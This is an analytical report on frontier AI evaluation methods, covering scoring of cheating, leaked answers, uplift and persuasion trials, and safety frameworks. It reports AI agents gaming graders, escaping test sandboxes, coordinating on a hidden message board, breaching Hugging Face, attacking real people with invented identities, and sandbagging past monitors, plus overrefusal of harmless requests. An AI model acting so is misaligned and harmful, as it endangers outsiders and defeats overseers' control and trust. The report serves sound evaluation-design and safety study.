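In the invented example, the choice of rule changes the score by eight points. The choice made a much larger difference when METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks, the length of task it would complete half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model obtained information about hidden tests that METR would use to grade its work. In another, it obtained hidden code that contained the expected answer.

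| Treatment of cheating | Score in the invented example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 32% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 35% | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 40% | More than 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon was at least 16 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

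A time horizon is this sensitive because it converts success rates into task lengths. Suppose a model's success rate falls by five percentage points each time task length doubles. If a more generous scoring rule raises every success rate by ten points, the model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, doubles twice to four times its original length.

METR also had too few long tasks for a precise estimate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take a person 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. As a result, the upper end of that interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

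METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. The evaluation's score was supposed to support the conclusion but contributed little to it. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

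How to score cheating depends on the claim being made. Someone who claims that a model has a skill should count cheating as failure, because a shortcut doesn't demonstrate the skill. But that rule gives the lowest score, which favors a developer who claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous. That developer should also report the score with cheating counted as success, and explain why the model's true ability is unlikely to be close to that higher score.

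In a hacking test, some cheating is itself evidence of a dangerous ability. A model that breaks into the grading system has shown some hacking ability, even if it hasn't shown that it can do the assigned task. Testers who record only a failure lose that information, so they should report such actions separately from the score.

### Tasks that nobody can solve

Faulty tasks cause the opposite error, a score that is too low, and can also encourage cheating. During the evaluation that AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model kept looking for another way to succeed and eventually tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

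It is often hard to tell an impossible task from a very difficult one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before July 2026 none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit flaws in software. For some tasks in the suite, there may be no known solution. If all 198 were impossible, no model could score more than 78%, and testers could correct a score as follows:

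score on solvable tasks = overall score × (all tasks / solvable tasks)

If the 198 tasks are impossible, a model with an overall score of 60% solved 77% of the solvable tasks. But if they are merely hard, excluding them would overstate the model's ability.

Some unsolved tasks are worth keeping, since they may be the only ones that can show whether the next model is better. Evaluators could base a suite's main score on tasks that a person or a scripted solution has completed, and report the others separately. AISI has said it will add checks that each task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it by the intended route.

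The unsolved tasks also played a large part in the breach of Hugging Face. They made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because an agent that has finished its task has less reason to look for help. But OpenAI also found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some turned to riskier methods as they spent longer on a task.

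OpenAI now plans to reward models in training for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should reduce one cause of cheating, but a model trained this way may also give up too early on hard tasks, and its score would then understate its ability. Testers would have to check whether the tasks it gave up on were really impossible.

### Answers that leak

A task also stops measuring what it should when the model can get the answer without doing the work. The record will show that a model looked up the answer during the test, but it may not show that the model remembered the answer from training. In the case Gekker and colleagues described, testers could tell that the model had remembered the answer only because it wrote down the result of a command it had never run.

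ExploitGym's answers leaked through material its makers had published. After some agents gained access to the internet, they read the paper about the test and its public code, and most soon worked out the hidden text they were supposed to find. The public version of the grader also checks whether a model used the intended weakness, so many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days to try to satisfy it. OpenAI's own version of the grader didn't include that check, so the extra attacks couldn't have improved their scores.

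OpenAI's grader would have passed a model that had the right text but had done none of the work. Checking the method as well would prevent such false passes. In this case, though, the agents kept attacking real systems partly because they believed somebody would check their method. A stricter grader can make cheating harder without stopping models from trying, so testers also need to contain the attempts.

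Answers can also leak from one run to another. OpenAI's agents used their message board to share discoveries they were supposed to make separately. In AISI's July test, an agent left accounts and files, as well as public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used them.

Copying between agents undermines the statistics as well as the individual scores, because the attempts are no longer independent. If one agent solves a task and two others copy its solution, the testers have evidence of only one success. The model may still be dangerous, because agents that pool their work can do more than any one of them alone, but the test was designed to measure a different ability.

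### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI ran ExploitGym to learn what several of its models could do and which safeguards they would need before release, so it gave the models weaker safeguards than its public products have. An internal research model, comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, caused most of the trouble.

The test machines weren't supposed to have internet access, but OpenAI let them install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to get online and to leave each other messages. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained some private data, and later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

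OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and the internet. In early July, heavy use by the agents brought down the shared service. The security team repaired and rebuilt it, but the people in charge of the repair didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI restarted the evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to get online and exchange messages. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later, and OpenAI didn't discover its models' part in it until 20 July.

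OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may seem to conflict with AISI's finding that reasoning often shows no sign of cheating, but OpenAI's monitor would have had many more chances. If each forbidden action has an independent 60% chance of leaving a sign in the reasoning, as AISI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests, five actions have a 99% chance of leaving at least one:

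1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

A monitor can therefore be good at detecting a long campaign and still miss many single shortcuts. OpenAI's estimate also benefits from hindsight, because the company improved the monitor after learning what to look for.

OpenAI has since tightened its isolation of test machines and restricted their internet access. It requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the monitor raises a severe alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the training or evaluation.

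The company also built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. That is reassuring about the public product, but it also means that a capability evaluation may remove the scaffold and instructions that keep a model within bounds. Testers who need to remove them have to make the environment more secure to compensate.

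### AISI's July runs

AISI discovered its incident, which didn't involve an escape, on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* says the Institute was comparing a new simulated network with an older one and deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents used that access against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but said that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

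GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions outside the test in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs. These figures don't give a reliable rate for either model because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

AISI's test design contributed to the behaviour in several ways. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the task's scope. AISI had also relied on the models' training instead of telling them what was off limits, and had not built monitoring to watch the runs as they happened. Its general security monitoring caught unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

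The faulty instructions don't explain everything, since in some runs an agent behaved the same way despite having all the information it needed. AISI also couldn't tell when the agents were treating the outside world as real or as part of the exercise. Anthropic judged its model's behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised to tighten control of internet access, monitor each run while it was under way, and review how it designs tests and their environments. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluation work. It described the changes as the first phase. In August, the centre's chief technology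 officer had warned that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough (quoted in Muncaster, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, 2026).

On 12 October, the UK's AI minister confirmed that AISI was testing leading models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, in addition to AISI's own pause, the US government had earlier blocked testing bodies outside the country from using such models. By December, AISI was publishing cyber results again. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of tokens. AISI had expected the test to remain difficult for several months.

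It is disputed whether newer models are less likely to act this way. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being evaluated.

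METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behaviour too. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. On that view, records without misbehaviour are reassuring only if testers have shown that their monitoring still works. The improvement isn't universal. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

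### Tests with internet access that nobody intended

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It blamed a misconfigured test environment that another company had supplied. According to *Модель Mythos від Anthropic створювала фейкові особистості для обману людей*, in the Ukrainian trade publication Компьютерное Обозрение, that company was Irregular, and the model had been led to believe it was in a simulation with no network when the internet connection was open.

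SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 runs. That is about one case per 47,000 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. Two of the organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the activity until the company told them. In one case, a model trying to solve a capture-the-flag challenge published malicious software that real machines later ran.

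OpenAI had a similar case in another test with Irregular. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did, and the target's invented name happened to match a real website. The model attacked the real site as if it were part of the exercise. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to the same fault in one evaluation scenario. It fixed the fault and described further work to document its test setups and recheck them.

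These cases are much weaker evidence of a model's bad tendencies than AISI's runs, because the instructions were false. A model that attacks a target its testers have named, on a network they have described as closed, may be following the rules as it understands them. The same attack would be stronger evidence if the model had learned that the target was real and continued. To interpret a model's actions, testers therefore need the instructions and network settings as well as the record of what it did.

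Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its internal ones. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* says the company had resumed external testing by 31 August with a new filter that runs during the test. If a model aggressively probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The filter will also end some runs in which the model did nothing wrong, so testers should report how often this happens. Counting those runs as failures would lower the model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability.

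### Why jailbreak tests would have missed these faults

All of the incidents began with testers asking models to hack, not with a hostile user trying to get past the models' safeguards. In OpenAI's and AISI's tests, the testers had deliberately weakened or switched off some of the safeguards. The models then did some of the hacking in places where the testers hadn't wanted it.

A jailbreak tester would have had no reason to check whether an internal service gave access to the internet, whether a task had a solution, or whether an invented company shared its name with a real one. Even a model that no hostile user could jailbreak might have attacked the real website in OpenAI's test with Irregular, because its instructions were to attack a target with the same name.

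Refusal rates have a related weakness. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In AISI's July runs, the trouble came from long chains of actions, many of which would have looked harmless on their own.

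These are faults of test design, even though the models deceived people and attacked outsiders, because testers can't rely on a model's good behaviour for containment when the test's conditions make that behaviour less likely. In AISI's case, the models clearly contributed too, since most of the 122 runs went as intended under similar conditions.

Testers can look for such faults by attacking the test environment themselves. In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that people and AI systems attack the controls around an agent before anyone relies on those controls. The agencies call this red-teaming, and they advise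 using AI systems for it only where a mistake couldn't harm critical systems. They also recommend limiting an agent's network access to an approved list of destinations.

A check of the test environment has to cover everything an agent could do with the access it is supposed to have, as well as whether it can escape. AISI had released a set of tests for escapes from isolated environments in March 2026, four months before its own incident. But the agents in the July incident used a connection that AISI had given them, so they did not need to escape.

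Some faults are found only after the test is over. SC Media suggests that companies buying an evaluation ask whether the evaluator could tell them, three months later, which runs had used a faulty configuration. To do this, the evaluator would need to have recorded the software version and settings for every run. It could also use those records to work out which scores to correct.

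## What trials with people add

A high score on a biology test shows that a model can give good answers, but a would-be attacker still has to use them. According to a METR post (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a beginner might not know what to ask, might not notice a wrong answer, or might ruin the experiment despite good advice.

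A randomised uplift trial tests how much of a model's ability reaches the person using it. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without a model and compare how many succeed. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in results is probably due to the model. Researchers can express uplift in two ways:

uplift ratio = success rate with the model / success rate without it

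uplift difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Rises in success rate from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% are both doublings, but the first adds one success per 100 attempts and the second adds 40.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They all had four hours of training in how to use models before the researchers assigned them to two groups. In one group, 77 people could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet.

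Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Staff provided equipment and materials but no instructions, so participants had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The five tasks represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people who had access to models completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 who did not.

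| Task | Internet only | With models | Uplift ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Pipetting (preliminary task) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

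The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but chance could explain each difference. The best evidence of a benefit comes from the task of growing cells. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025), though Hong and colleagues didn't correct for testing several tasks.

Models also seem to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step than of the group without. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

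### What nine completions can rule out

If models made no difference, the group with models would still get at least four of the nine completions about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gives no evidence that models helped people finish the core sequence. But the interval for the ratio of completion rates is so wide that models could have cut the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

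Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of about 2.1 and a difference of 21.6 percentage points. The interval for the ratio includes 2.1, so the trial didn't rule out the relative effect it was designed to detect. It did rule out the planned difference, because the interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points. If 100 similar novices worked under the same conditions, models would probably add no more than about seven completions.

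With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical analysis that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. It gave an uplift ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that models help at all. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it makes a fivefold effect very unlikely for those models and users.

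A modest gain on each task could add up over a long project. If models independently multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 on each of three tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. The trial showed no sign of this. The combined analysis gave a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Unlike the participants, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and use the product of each task in the next one. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and more practice with models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

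### Why good answers helped so little

Refusals could have reduced the help participants got. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, but the models may still have refused some requests because of their training. Counting the refusals in the chat records would show how much they mattered.

Hong and colleagues attribute the weak effect to other causes. For the DNA task, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. Participants who used models more were not clearly better at growing cells, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture to a model.

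*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on a study in which novices spent up to 13 hours working on biology problems on a computer, with no physical work. According to Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, novices with models consistently outperformed those who could only search the internet. On one test their performance was about four times as high, and on several tests they surpassed experts.

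However, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices didn't make full use of the models' ability even on tasks that involved no laboratory work. The physical work may also help explain why the gain was fourfold on a computer and 1.4-fold in the laboratory, but the studies used different tasks and people, so we can't tell from them how much that work matters.

The laboratory result is also getting old, because participants did most of the work before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back. A developer could check this without repeating the whole trial by testing a new model on the steps where the old ones failed, such as choosing the right DNA fragments. If the new model does much better, the 2025 trial is no longer good evidence that the new model would give novices little help.

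### From laboratory uplift to an outbreak

Even a precise estimate of uplift wouldn't show how much more likely an attack had become, since that also depends on how many people try. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, specialists and people with strong forecasting records thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

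The risk would plausibly grow more slowly than the uplift, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. But the forecast is a weak basis for policy. The forecasters greatly overestimated how well novices would do, expecting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core sequence. Their risk estimates converged after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, but this may mean only that they were relying on the same information. A world in which models gave a fivefold uplift would probably also differ in other ways, such as having better tools for detecting and treating disease, so the forecast doesn't isolate the effect of the uplift.

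### Measuring persuasion on people directly

Testers can measure whether a model changes people's minds by trying it on them, but they can't let someone try to cause an outbreak to see whether a model helps. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most of the researchers work at AISI or the University of Oxford. The models included 2026 releases such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

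In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a model or a human persuader. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. In most groups of persuaders, the best performers could win up to £1,000.

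| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This may have helped slightly, but any improvement was within the margin of error.

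The models' lead seems to have come from how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models' replies to roughly human length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Groups of persuaders that made more factual claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

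The test may have exaggerated this advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep the human persuaders from using AI-written text, and the persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A political campaign could give its staff prepared answers to paste in.

The fourth experiment measured people's actions rather than their stated beliefs. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised average donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. The model was about three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

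The effects had mostly faded by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the first three experiments about the same policies again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation might still matter the day before an election. The study doesn't show whether repeated conversations would have a lasting effect.

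This is much more direct evidence than a grader's rating of how persuasive a model's writing is. But it doesn't measure what a propagandist would gain. The participants were paid, and their political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A propagandist would have to find people willing to talk to a stranger for that long, and the number of people reached might matter more than how persuasive each conversation was.

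### Whether an ability can be dangerous in itself

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that the phrase "dangerous capability" confuses an ability with its use. Writing malware, for example, is a harmful application of general programming skill, and defenders can use the same skill to protect their systems. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 used its persuasiveness to raise money for children, but a swindler could use the same ability to defraud someone. Most people could do serious harm if they wanted to, but social norms and incentives stop them. Burden would rather have evaluators identify the circumstances and incentives that predictably lead to dangerous behaviour.

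He also thinks the phrase draws attention away from harms that don't come from a "dangerous" ability. A medical system that treats some patients badly because of their race or sex is dangerous because of what it fails to do, and a search for hacking or weapons skills would miss this problem.

Threat models answer part of this criticism. An evaluator who uses one only has to claim that programming skill would remove a particular attacker's obstacle, not that the skill is dangerous in itself. In misuse, the attacker supplies the motive, so Burden's comparison with people who could do harm but don't is more relevant to models acting on their own.

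But a threat model can be wrong about what stops attackers. Hong and colleagues note that growing cells was expected to be hard for novices because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. If a developer had treated that skill as the main barrier to an attack, it would have tested whether models could teach something many novices can learn without them.

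Even a correct threat model covers only the harm that attackers could do with an ability. The participants in the laboratory trial were learning techniques that biology students use every day, so a university would welcome an uplift ratio of 1.4 that would worry a biosecurity agency. To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to weigh that harm against the benefit to everyone else. A threat model also doesn't apply to Burden's patients, since no attacker is involved.

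"Dangerous capability" is therefore a reasonable shorthand when evaluators specify the attacker, the harm and the obstacle that the model removes. Without those details, Burden's objection holds, and a high score shows only that the model is good at something. His proposal can't replace capability tests for misuse, because developers have to decide whether to release a model before they see what attackers do with it. But he reasonably asks that a test predict what happens outside it, and trials with people are one of the few ways to check whether it does.

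## What developers report and what rules require

Twelve companies have published policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that describe how they decide whether to release a model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, say such a policy should set a limit for a capability test and a standard that safeguards must meet if a model exceeds that limit. If the safeguards can't meet the standard, the company should stop development or release until they do.

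A company might decide that if a model completes a simulated network intrusion in more than 20% of attempts, it can go on sale only after experts have spent 100 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. The capability evaluation comes first, so a mistake there does more damage than a later one. If the model scores 10% because the testers used a poor scaffold, the company doesn't have to add the stronger safeguards or test them.

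### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a High and a Critical level for each type of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

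OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical, and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the definition of Critical, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later. OpenAI also applied the stronger safeguards inside the company, because a model with these skills could do harm during training or testing even without a malicious user.

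The automated tests were less informative than they looked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component. In one run, however, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. The version in OpenAI's published charts had the wider permissions given to vetted security professionals, so the results show what Astra can do for them rather than for ordinary customers.

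OpenAI also had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system in a laboratory. Astra had web access and could direct up to 64 copies of itself. Experts supervised it but weren't allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI told Astra to try again on the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

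Irregular tested Astra independently and got a weaker result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of Astra's attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. The results may differ because OpenAI chose easier targets or used more computing power. Either way, two successful attacks are weak evidence that a model can break into "many" hardened systems.

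This weakness matters little, because the finding led OpenAI to add protections. If Astra isn't Critical, the result is some delay and inconvenience. The same amount of evidence would be much less acceptable for a claim that a model is *not* dangerous.

### The same model's biology results

OpenAI judged Astra's capability in biology to be High but not Critical. High means a model could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat. Critical means it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without people.

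To test for High capability, OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work. The model it tested still refused some of the questions, and OpenAI calculated a second score that counted every refusal as correct.

| Questions | Limit, based on experts' scores | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
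| Practical know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the questions about practical know-how, the treatment of refusals decides the result. There were 60 questions, so the two scores imply that Astra answered 38 correctly and declined or only partly answered 16. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method the result would be

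38 / (60 − 16) ≈ 86%

which is also above the limit. This assumes that Astra would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, and they may have been harder. Counting refusals as correct avoids that assumption, but it has its own drawback. OpenAI notes that Astra refused more questions than earlier models did, so part of the rise in its adjusted scores came from safety training and not from greater ability.

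For the Critical level, OpenAI used four prediction tasks, such as estimating how a small change to a protein affects what it does. Where it had trained the model to refuse, it reported results from a helpful-only version. Astra scored below all four limits, though OpenAI calls them preliminary and based three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. On the protein task, the limit was 0.60; the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is sensible because removing refusals can also reduce ability.

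OpenAI says it tried different scaffolds and prompts, and it describes all its results as lower bounds. It lists further training among the methods that might bring out more ability, and further training worked best in the experiments with deliberately hidden abilities. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to underperform on tests, could do so without alerting monitors designed to detect sandbagging. A clean monitoring record is therefore weak evidence that Astra didn't hold back in biology, though the finding doesn't show that it did. So OpenAI's conclusion that Astra isn't Critical in biology has weaker support than its conclusion that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity.

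OpenAI found some faults in its own tests. Staff who read the records of an older biology evaluation saw that some versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a setting on the test machine. The company is retiring that evaluation. It also used an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the test machines offline and checks whether a model exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI's own version lacked that check during the breach of Hugging Face.

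### How OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards

OpenAI first tested Astra's refusals with the model's other protections off. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI's attack programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attack program not used in Astra's training, to check that the model hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks.

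OpenAI then attacked the whole system by replaying old jailbreaks, varying them and searching automatically for new ones. One part of this work used about 200,000 GPU-hours. The search found new jailbreaks that got the system to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

Four private firms also tried to break the safeguards, with more information about what had blocked them than a customer would have. OpenAI counted a jailbreak as serious only if it got past the safeguards and left the model able to do the work, as measured by ExploitBench. This is a better standard than counting answers without a refusal because it accounts for the jailbreak tax. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met the standard. But OpenAI's account doesn't give the hours they spent or the number of attacks they tried, so readers can't estimate how much effort a jailbreak would take.

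SecureBio's results on biology were more mixed. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered about one in six, though some of those answers may have been harmless. Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for the earlier model.

Approved security professionals can use a less restricted version of Astra through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When asked to write exploits to confirm that flaws were real, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For these users, the main protections are identity checks, account security and monitoring. A jailbreak test of the ordinary product doesn't measure how easily a criminal could get or steal such an account.

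OpenAI's leaders made the final decision to release Astra on the advice of an internal safety group, using a longer, unpublished report on safeguards.

### Claude Opus 5.5, judged by comparison

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2.

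Anthropic argues mainly by comparing Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The two models' evaluation results differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of CB-2. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human experts. It therefore released the model with the same biological safeguards as two earlier models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

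A comparison like this saves work but carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement. If Anthropic failed to bring out what Mythos 5.1 could do, a similar result for Opus 5.5 isn't reassuring. MCNAIR published an outside review of how Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 wasn't CB-2. Such a review examines the capability finding itself, which people running a jailbreak test of the same model would assume is correct.

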